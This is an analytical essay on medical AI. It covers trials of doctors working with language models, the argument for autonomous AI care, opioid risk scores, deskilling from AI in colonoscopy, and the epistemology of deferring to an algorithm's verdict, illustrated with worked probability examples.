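The models behind all these systems are now old. MIRA used GPT-4o, and the part of AMIE that talked to patients used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Topol called both systems' models obsolete in June. The published figures probably understate what current models can do with a written case. But a newer model would still work from text, so it could not take into account that a patient is grey and sweating unless somebody wrote it down.

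### When doctors use the algorithm

Most hospitals that adopt such a system will give it to doctors as clinical decision support, so how well doctors perform with it also matters. The first trials were discouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases in 2023 and 2024, either with GPT-4 or with conventional resources alone. Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, while GPT-4 by itself scored 42%. On a set of diagnostic cases from another early trial, access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores, from 74% to 76%, although GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

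Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the way doctors worked with the model was to blame. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case independently, compare its answer with the clinician's, and comment on any disagreements. Seventy clinicians worked on up to six written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and the others gave their answers before seeing it.

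Clinicians scored 75% on average without the AI, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the aided clinicians' scores. The trial therefore doesn't show that adding clinicians worsened the AI's results, and it gives no sign that they improved them. When the AI gave a second opinion, the clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

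Some of those falls may be due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested for it directly. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose recommendations contained no errors.

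The trial shows that trained physicians don't reliably catch an AI's mistakes, at least in written cases under time pressure. Because the comparison group had good advice, the gap of almost 12 points combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two. Errors also appeared in half the cases, a much higher rate than a doctor would meet with a good system, although rarer errors might be even harder to catch.

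Clinicians can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 61 published cases, with or without a clinician's notes on the likely diagnosis. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. If a doctor tells the AI what she thinks and it agrees, it may be repeating her mistake rather than independently confirming her diagnosis.

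Medical Economics summarises two reviews of studies on people working with AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that teamwork helped when the humans were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. If a doctor corrects four of an algorithm's mistakes but overturns eight of its right answers, for example, the team gets four fewer answers right than the algorithm would alone, though this does not settle when she should override it.

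In trials with written cases, however, the doctor and the AI usually read the same text. Outside the trial, a doctor may know that her patient exaggerates, has stopped taking his tablets, or looks much worse than he did last week. If doctors mainly add information that the AI lacks, these trials exclude most of what they add. The evidence that doctors add little to a better algorithm is therefore much stronger for assessing written cases than for looking after patients.

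### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They reject the common view that AI should support physicians. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease, and they expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills. Since a human who corrects a better AI tends to make its results worse, they conclude that AI alone is likely to give the best care at these tasks. In a line quoted by epocrates, they say this prospect is "unsettling but seems probable". They think such systems could be ready for some clinical work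 by 2030.

Part of their case is that people supervise algorithms poorly. According to Medical Economics, they cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. They may be right about this, but the trial in Pakistan found that physicians trusted an AI too much. Doctors can make both mistakes, and their supervision is not a safeguard if they accept an algorithm's wrong answers and reject its right ones.

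The essay also compares medicine to chess, where teams of humans and computers were once better than computers alone but had fallen behind by 2017. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Everything relevant to a chess game is on the board, so the human partner sees nothing that the computer doesn't. Chess also has an undisputed result within hours, so it was clear when the human partners had stopped helping. Medicine has this kind of feedback for a few tasks, such as seizure forecasting, but not for most of the five the essay lists.

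Some of the evidence for the AI's superiority is also less direct than the percentages suggest. The paper cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9%. The physicians reviewed only 302 of those cases, though the gap is much too large to be explained by that difference. But complex published cases test knowledge of rare diseases, and most patients don't have rare diseases.

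The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that AI remains unpredictable under some kinds of testing. They also mention a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features and in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Because atypical patients are a minority, good average results can hide poor performance on their cases.

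Three of the four authors have business interests in the subject. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, is also a venture partner at the investment firm Oak HC/FT, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. That article attacks JAMA for publishing the essay and notes that Curai could benefit from the regulatory change the essay recommends. These interests are a reason to check the cited studies before relying on the authors' selection, though they don't make the argument wrong.

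The American Medical Association, which has an interest in the outcome because it represents doctors, insists that physicians must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that he doubted people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. His first point is about what patients want, which might change if the AI saved more lives. His second is fair, but Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to particular cognitive tasks, and a doctor could leave one of these to an algorithm while remaining responsible for the patient.

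### Better answers and healthier patients

Ranji offers a more serious reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, comparing the evidence for AI with decades of attempts to improve hospitals. Hospitals measured whether staff followed recommended steps, because that was easier than measuring whether patients got better. Some of the steps turned out to have little to do with recovery. Ranji thinks researchers are repeating this mistake when they score an AI on its diagnoses or its agreement with guidelines.

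*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes his example, a large trial in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without a full medical degree, to use the clinics' electronic records with or without help from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures over 14 days. Officers with the AI wrote better documentation and treatment plans. But ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the AI and 2.0% without it.

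This trial is much better evidence about patients than any set of written cases, but it doesn't refute the JAMA essay. The AI only advised the clinical officers, so Emanuel and his co-authors could answer that it might have done better alone. The trial also recorded only about 200 treatment failures, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks with or without treatment. A modest benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected. The trial does show that better paperwork and plans don't guarantee a visible improvement in health.

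A correct diagnosis may not help if the treating doctor has already reached it, there is no good treatment, or the patient doesn't take the drug. The AI's other recommendations can also do harm. Brodeur told eWeek (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*) that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk. In the Boston study, doctors had already treated all 76 patients, so the model's output could not help or harm them. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study with Brodeur, told Narang (2026) that its results hold for real clinical data but don't mean that deploying the model would make a difference to care.

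*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, likens such studies to physicians' licensing examinations. The comparison seems about right. The tests are useful for ruling systems out, because a system that fails on written cases is unlikely to do well with patients. But passing them does not justify unsupervised use, just as a written examination alone does not qualify a new doctor to practise unsupervised.

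Topol proposes randomised trials that would compare the outcomes of patients cared for by AI alone, by clinicians alone, or by both together. He doesn't expect such a trial soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models are still improving quickly.

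## The sole-evidence problem: how other evidence goes missing and what is lost

Trials that compare AI with doctors usually concern questions on which a patient could consult both. The sole-evidence problem is the difficulty of judging and acting on an algorithm's output when the patient and her clinician have no other usable evidence on the question. The label is not standard. Philosophers who write about epistemic authority call an authority's word the "sole" or "only" reason for a belief, but they often have in mind a person who has other reasons and must decide whether to let the authority's word replace them. A woman with the Melbourne implant and no aura has no such reasons. At most, she knows roughly how often she has seizures, but not whether one is more likely than usual this afternoon.

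An algorithm can become the only evidence in three ways. Sometimes no other evidence exists, as with the implant. Sometimes other evidence exists but people set it aside, as when a doctor trusts a risk score over a patient's report of her own pain. And sometimes the evidence is out of reach or has decayed, because the nearest specialist is hours away or because the doctors on duty have lost the skill that the software took over. (An algorithm might also be the only evidence of what an unconscious patient would want, which raises further problems.)

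The remedy depends on how the other evidence went missing. Nobody can give the implant's wearer a second source of evidence just by being more careful. But a doctor can recover a patient's testimony by listening to it, and a hospital can maintain its staff's skills if it pays for practice.

### A risk score and a patient in pain

In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) retells the story of Kathryn, a young woman who took opioid tablets that mostly controlled her severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. When she went to hospital in severe pain, the staff gave her opioids, but a couple of days later they discharged her without explanation while she was still unwell. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her. It turned out that she had a high score from NarxCare, software that uses prescription records to estimate a patient's risk of opioid misuse or overdose. Nobody had told her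 that an automated system was involved.

*The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 prescription monitoring programmes in the United States use NarxCare, although other researchers say just over 20 states do. NarxCare's maker, Bamboo Health, says nobody should treat the information as "sole justification" for providing or refusing a drug. Pozzi doubts that this warning does much to protect patients. A doctor who prescribes opioids to a flagged patient risks a reputation as an overprescriber and could lose her licence, so she has a strong reason to follow the score whatever the patient tells her.

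In her dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), Pozzi argues that a score like this can lower a patient's credibility whether or not the score is accurate. If the doctor believes the score by default, a patient's account that contradicts it no longer counts as evidence. Pozzi calls this epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower".

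Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that discounting someone's testimony is unjust only if the testimony deserved more credit, and that critics have to show this rather than assume it. He also distinguishes automation bias from prejudice, since a doctor who trusts software too readily is making a mistake but may not be prejudiced against the patient. Hummel borrows a comparison with airline passengers, who have a strong interest in a safe flight but mostly know too little to have a say in how the plane is flown.

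Hummel is right that the critics have to supply the evidence. But the comparison with passengers doesn't fit a report of pain, because Kathryn knew better than anyone how much she hurt. It would fit better if she had insisted that she could never become addicted. And a score that indicates a high risk of overdose is a reason to be careful with opioids, but it is no evidence against her report of pain.

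Her testimony could also have helped her doctors interpret the score. Patients with serious illnesses tend to see several specialists, and seeing more prescribers raises the score. Kathryn could have told her doctors whether this explained her score. If they ignored her account, they missed evidence they could have had by asking, whether or not they wronged her in Fricker's sense.

The score would need to be very good to make up for this, and outsiders can't tell whether it is. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, researchers have validated few systems for estimating overdose risk. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild NarxCare's score from technical documentation its maker released in 2023. The documentation describes a fairly simple formula based on factors such as the number of prescribers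 and pharmacies and the size of the doses. The reconstructed models had a positive predictive value between 1% and 32%, compared with the 75% the maker reports.

The figures are not directly comparable, because the maker trained its model on overdose deaths in one Midwestern state, whereas Wang and colleagues had to predict other outcomes, such as treatment for opioid addiction, in other groups of patients. They argue that independent researchers cannot find out why the figures differ, because key parts of the model are proprietary, but they don't claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

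### What a second source would add

Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of a seizure on any given afternoon, and her implant has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Over 10,000 afternoons, she would have seizures on 500, and the implant would warn her on 450 of these. It would also give 950 false alarms on the other 9,500 afternoons. Of the 1,400 warnings, 450 would be correct, so a warning raises the probability of a seizure from 5% to 32%.

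Suppose she has a second source of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the implant's. It would also warn her on 405 of the 450 afternoons when the implant's warning is correct, but on only 95 of the 950 afternoons when the implant gives a false alarm. When both sources warn her, they are therefore right 405 times out of 500, or 81%.

The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of a seizure start at 1 to 19. A warning is nine times as likely before a seizure as at other times (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9 to 19, or 32%. A second, independent warning multiplies them by nine again, giving 81 to 19, or 81%. If the second source gives no warning, the odds are instead divided by nine, and her probability of a seizure returns to 5%.

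A 32% chance is often high enough to act on. If a precaution would fully prevent a harm, it is worth taking whenever its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. At 32%, she should take any such precaution whose burden is less than about a third of the harm. Getting out of a pool takes a few minutes, and a seizure in the water could kill her. She should get out even if a second source disagrees, because even a 5% chance of a seizure in the water is far too high.

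A second source is more useful when the precaution has serious drawbacks. Suppose a fast-acting drug would leave her drowsy for the rest of the day, and she thinks this is about half as bad as the seizure it would prevent. She should take it if the chance of a seizure is 81%, but not if it is 32%. With only the implant, she can't tell which warnings justify the drug, so she has to make the same choice after every one.

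She also loses protection on the afternoons without a warning, because the implant would miss 50 of her 500 seizures and an independent second source would catch 45 of those. When the implant gives no warning, her risk falls to about 0.6%, so she has good reason to go swimming, but nothing else will warn her if the implant is wrong.

### Second opinions that repeat the first

All of this depends on the second source being independent. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that one has influenced the other. The important question is whether they make the same mistakes. If the second source always copies the implant, it repeats all 950 false alarms, and the probability of a seizure when both warn her stays at 32%. If it copies the implant half the time and judges independently the other half, their agreement raises the probability only to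 45%.

A weak but independent source can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats existing evidence. Suppose a neurologist could judge the risk with a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%, without seeing the implant's output. If he agreed with the implant, the probability would rise from 32% to 59%. A source that only repeated the implant's output would add nothing, however accurate it looked in a trial.

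Clinicians easily lose their independence once they have seen the algorithm's answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong or it missed a cancer. Asking doctors to form a view first avoids this but may not give the best results, since clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did at least as well when they saw the AI's analysis first. A hospital might therefore show the AI's analysis first if it wants the best answer in each case, but ask for the doctor's view first if it wants to know when the AI is wrong.

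Agreement can mislead even if the doctor judged first. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that "false confirmation" errors occur in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. In these errors, the clinician makes an initial judgment, the AI agrees, and the clinician stops checking although both are wrong. In the seizure example, the two sources were independent, but both still gave a false alarm on 95 of the 500 afternoons when they agreed.

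A second algorithm may be no more independent than a clinician who has seen the first one's output. If two developers train their models on the same badly labelled recordings, both models can learn the same mistake. Models from different companies can also fail together if they take their input from the same damaged electrode. Checking how often the second model is wrong on cases the first got wrong would show how much their errors overlap.

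### When doctors stop practising

A doctor can independently check the software only if she can still do the task without it. *Ontological deskilling* describes the usual account of how she might lose this ability. Once clinicians delegate a task to software, they have fewer chances to repeat it and correct their own mistakes, so their skill weakens.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, and was on some days and off others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months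 afterwards on days when it was off. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

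Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reported criticisms by Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI. He noted that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors might have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits.

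Tiredness may not be the best explanation. Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been no busier than before, but their patients may have been different. Consistent with this, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would fall both with and without AI.

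Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. The study can't show which explanation is right, since the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When software reliably finds growths, doctors may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift is safe only if hospitals measure performance with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating.

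A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but afterwards their rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

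The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. That would be reassuring for a hospital that wants to give up its AI, but less so for a patient whose appointment falls on the day the system crashes, because her doctor would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

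Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, described this sort of dependence in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026): "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." The surgeon Nabil Chehade was less worried. He had once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but the technology improved until they rarely needed to. He may be right about treatment, but a skill doctors no longer need to treat patients can still help them notice the software's mistakes if they maintain it.

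In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that it has no established solution. For now, the evidence is strong enough to justify testing doctors without AI, but too weak to show how much skill they lose.

### Evidence about the algorithm

A patient with no other evidence about this afternoon may still have evidence about the implant. She can find out how often its past warnings were correct, whether its estimates are well calibrated, when engineers last retrained it and whether the electrodes are working. From this she can learn how seriously to take its warnings in general, but not whether today's warning is false.

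It can also supply a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the support a piece of evidence gives. Suppose her handset shows that an electrode is broken, and engineers know that this fault makes the red light come on at random. A red light is then as likely before a quiet afternoon as before a seizure, so her risk goes back to 5%. The fault removes her reason for thinking she is in more danger than usual, without giving her a reason to think she is safe.

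Gradual decline is harder to notice. Suppose she has two seizures a month, or about eight over four months, and the implant's sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%. At 90%, the implant would miss three or more of the eight only about 4% of the time, so three misses would be a good reason to call the clinic. But at 60%, it would still miss two or fewer about 32% of the time, giving her little reason to suspect a problem. Many of the Melbourne algorithms needed retraining about every four months, so by the time she had enough evidence, the retraining might already be due.

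Clinicians may have plenty of evidence about each patient and still not notice that an algorithm is bad. Sánchez describes a model already used in hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors and nurses can check its score against the patient's temperature, blood pressure and blood tests. Yet in independent testing, the model ranked patients poorly. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sánchez also reports that nobody had detected the decline in its calibration during routine use.

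Staff who ignore a bad score and treat the patient correctly may never report it, and each error looks like an isolated case. Someone has to compare the scores with the outcomes across many patients. The implant's warnings are easier to check than the sepsis model's scores because its electrodes record both the seizures and the signals that come before them, so engineers don't have to rely on anyone's memory.

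### Warnings that prevent their own test

This advantage disappears if the patient acts on a warning and prevents the seizure. Suppose that in the earlier example she takes a drug after every warning, and it prevents four out of five seizures. Of the 450 seizures that the implant correctly predicted, only 90 now happen, so her 1,400 warnings seem to be right about 6% of the time instead of 32%. The implant also seems less sensitive, because the 50 seizures it missed still happen. It now appears to predict 90 out of 140, or 64%, although it is working as well as before.

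She might reasonably conclude that the implant is poor and stop acting on its warnings. Retraining could make this worse. If engineers label the alarms on quiet afternoons as false, the algorithm may learn to ignore the patterns that come before her seizures. She could also make the opposite mistake if the implant gives only false alarms but she believes that the drug works, because every quiet afternoon would then look like a success.

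Other precautions leave the evidence intact. Getting out of the pool protects her from drowning but doesn't stop the seizure, so she and her doctors can still see whether the warning was right. Refusing to prescribe opioids because of a high risk score is more like giving the drug. If the patient never overdoses, nobody can tell whether the refusal prevented an overdose or the score was wrong. The doctor may also never learn about her untreated pain, especially if he has stopped seeing her.

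The Melbourne developers avoided the problem at first by recording each patient's seizures before switching on the lights. Engineers could repeat these silent periods later, or withhold a random share of the warnings and compare what happened with and without them. Either method would restore the missing feedback, but the patient would miss some warnings that might have protected her. This is easier to justify early on, when nobody knows whether the warnings help, than after she has come to depend on them.

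### Is a statistical forecast about this patient?

Someone could object that none of these percentages is about the patient herself. The 32% describes many afternoons, but she wants to know about this one. Philosophers of law discuss a similar problem in which a bus hits a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence about its owner is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people think a court should not hold the company liable on this evidence. They are more willing to accept the word of an eyewitness, even one who is right only 80% of the time.

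One explanation is that the eyewitness's statement depends on which bus was there. If the bus had belonged to another company, he would probably have said so, whereas the company's share of the buses would have been 80% in either case. The patient's 5% base rate is like the company's share, because it is the same every afternoon. The red light is more like the eyewitness's statement, because it depends on what her brain is doing at the time and would stay off on most afternoons without a seizure. The light is therefore evidence about her, although people need many cases to work out how reliable it is. The same is true of an ordinary blood test.

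The objection is stronger against the opioid score. The prescription records are the patient's own, but the formula comes from what happened to other people. If she sees six doctors for a complicated illness, she will have six prescribers whether or not she is misusing her drugs. Refusing to treat her is also closer to a verdict than leaving a swimming pool is, because a woman who gets out of the pool blames nobody. People who would not hold the bus company liable may think it unfair to blame someone because of a statistic about others, and a doctor who turns a patient away as a likely misuser does something similar.

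Even for the implant, 32% is the right figure only if she knows nothing else relevant. If she forgot her medication last night, her risk may well be higher than the implant's past record suggests, and she would have a little evidence besides the implant.

### Who could notice an error

The drug-interaction alert, the sepsis score and the implant differ in what other evidence people can consult and in who can catch a mistake.

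| Tool | Other evidence about the case | Who could notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | The patient's history, reference works, a pharmacist, later blood tests | The prescriber, often before the patient takes the drug |
| Sepsis score | Temperature, blood pressure, blood tests, how ill the patient looks | Doctors and nurses in a single case; for a lasting fault, someone who compares scores with outcomes |
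| Seizure implant, for a wearer with no aura | None until the seizure begins | The wearer after some missed seizures; engineers or clinicians who review the recordings; perhaps nobody, if she takes a preventive drug after a false alarm |

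## Should the algorithm's verdict replace other reasons?

Suppose a patient's implant shows a blue light, which means a seizure is unlikely, but she has just noticed the metallic taste that usually comes a minute before one. The implant may be more reliable overall than the taste. Philosophers disagree about whether she should weigh the taste against the light or stop treating the taste as evidence. A doctor who reads a scan differently from her hospital's software faces the same choice.

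### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons on the question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea mainly for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Zagzebski, as quoted by Jäger, holds that an authority's belief in a statement p gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes a similar definition from Arnon Keren, in which an authority's statement gives people a reason to believe it and also a reason to disregard their other evidence.

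Jäger separates two claims. The first is that people should adopt the authority's belief, including its degree of confidence. The second is that they should base this belief only on the fact that the authority holds it. They can do this without forgetting their own reasons. The patient would still notice the taste but give it no weight.

On the total evidence view, people should weigh the authority's verdict together with their other reasons, though the verdict can count for far more than all the others combined. Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy all defend versions of this view but differ over how completely to reject preemption. Jäger and Dormandy accept that it can be appropriate, for example when a person is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Jäger counts Lackey among those who think it never is, although in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* she rejects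 any general policy, whether of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own or of always replacing one's own.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. Applied to a doctor and an algorithm, it goes like this:

1. On questions of this kind, the algorithm is right more often than the doctor.
2. If she always adopts its verdict, she will be right exactly as often as it is.
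3. If she lets her own reasons count, she will sometimes reach a different verdict, and then she will usually be wrong.
4. So she will be right most often if she lets the algorithm's verdict replace her own reasons.

Suppose the question has two equally likely answers, such as whether a lump is cancerous. The algorithm is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

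| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 630 | 270 |
| Algorithm wrong | 70 | 30 |

The doctor and the algorithm disagree in 340 cases, and the doctor is right in 70 of these, or 21%. If she always followed her own judgment, she would get 700 cases right. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get 800 right on average, and if she always followed the algorithm, 900. As long as she can't tell in which of the disagreements she is right, she should adopt the algorithm's answer in all of them.

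But she can do this without discarding her own reasons. The algorithm's verdict favours its answer by 9 to 1, and the doctor's favours hers by 7 to 3. When they disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 in favour of the algorithm's answer, so it has a 79% chance of being right. When they agree, the odds are 63 to 3, or about 95%. A doctor who weighs both verdicts correctly therefore gives the same answers as one who copies the algorithm, and also gets 900 cases right. The two views differ here only about how confident she should be. If she lets the algorithm's verdict replace her own, she will be 90% sure every time, which is too low when the verdicts agree and too high when they disagree.

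This can affect whether a doctor operates. Suppose an operation is worth its risks only if the chance of cancer is above 85%. A doctor who is always 90% sure of the algorithm's answer would operate whenever that answer was cancer. A doctor who also weighed her own verdict would operate when she and the algorithm both concluded it was cancer, and order another test when they disagreed.

The third step of the argument is therefore false for someone who weighs her own reasons well, though it is true for someone who gives them too much weight. People who work with an algorithm that is better than they are often do worse than the algorithm alone, so preemption could still be a useful rule for doctors who weigh their reasons badly.

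The doctor needs a special reason to justify overruling the algorithm, one that raises her chance of being right from 21% to more than half. Such a reason must be about four times as likely to turn up when she is right as when the algorithm is right. A vague feeling that something is wrong probably isn't enough, because her 70% accuracy already reflects the cases in which she had such feelings. Learning that the software had analysed another patient's scan would easily be enough.

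### Has the algorithm already used her reasons?

These figures assume that the doctor's errors and the algorithm's are independent. Suppose the algorithm already uses everything the doctor relies on, and uses it better, so that its chance of being right is 90% whether or not she agrees. With the same overall accuracies, they would agree in 750 cases out of 1,000, and the algorithm would be right in 675 of those and in 225 of the 250 where they disagreed. A doctor who was 90% sure of the algorithm's verdict every time would now be correctly calibrated, and one who became 95% sure because the algorithm agreed with her would be counting the same evidence twice.

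Preemptionists often have this kind of case in mind. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann imagines a pupil called Sara who learns that Einstein rejected the idea that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that he was wrong. But Einstein had surely considered this sort of experience and was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara weighs her own experience alongside his verdict, her opinion will differ slightly from his, and the difference will probably be a mistake.

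Grundmann and Jan Constantin explain this with an ordinary kind of defeater. Suppose a woman sees objects that look red, and a colleague tells her that red lamps are lighting them. The objects may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so. Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's verdict affects a layperson's evidence in a similar way, because it indicates that someone more competent has already evaluated that evidence.

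Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that more than one conclusion would be equally rational. The argument also covers only reasons within the expert's domain, which Grundmann defines partly by the expert's methods. A doctor with a brain scan can't overrule a patient who feels terrible pain, because the patient knows about the pain by a different method. Even on this preemptionist view, a high opioid risk score could not replace Kathryn's report of her own pain. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel also defends a limited version of preemptionism, which holds that people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

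Critics object that authorities often miss something. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and walked off without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Constantin and Grundmann think laypeople should generally assume that the authority has considered their reasons, but Jäger asks what justifies that assumption.

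This question is often easier to answer about an algorithm than about a flight instructor, because developers can list the algorithm's inputs. The Melbourne implant used only recordings of brain activity. So a patient who has forgotten to take her tablets knows that the algorithm was not given this fact, although the recordings may reflect some of its effects. In such cases Grundmann's conditions fail, and even a preemptionist should let her use what she knows. Lange worries that people will instead assume that an algorithm with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. Makers of medical software could reduce this risk by showing users which inputs the algorithm used.

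Dormandy argues that an authority's verdict and a reason of one's own can together support a belief better than the verdict alone. This is right when the errors are independent, as the rise from 90% to 95% shows. It fails if the algorithm has already made full use of the same reason, because the doctor's agreement then adds nothing. A hospital could find out which is the case by having doctors record their opinions before they see the algorithm's output. If the algorithm is right more often when they agree with it, their opinions contain information that preemption would discard.

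Constantin and Grundmann also address people who have good evidence of their own. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. They say she may trust her eyes, because her method is now at least as good as the astronomer's and the question has left the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then lose authority even if the layperson did see the comet, which seems odd when the prediction was correct. It is less odd if losing authority only means that the layperson no longer needs an astronomer to tell her what she can see. Similarly, the patient with the metallic taste may have a better method than the implant for telling whether a seizure is a minute away. If her aura is reliable, both views allow her to act on it by sitting down somewhere safe.

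### Authorities that go wrong

Keren also bases an argument for preemption on trust. Trusting someone means lowering one's guard, and a person who keeps weighing her own reasons is still guarding against being misled. So anyone who fully trusts a speaker preempts. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees and that it is often unwise to lower one's guard completely. The argument is even weaker for algorithms, since a patient can check her implant without insulting anyone.

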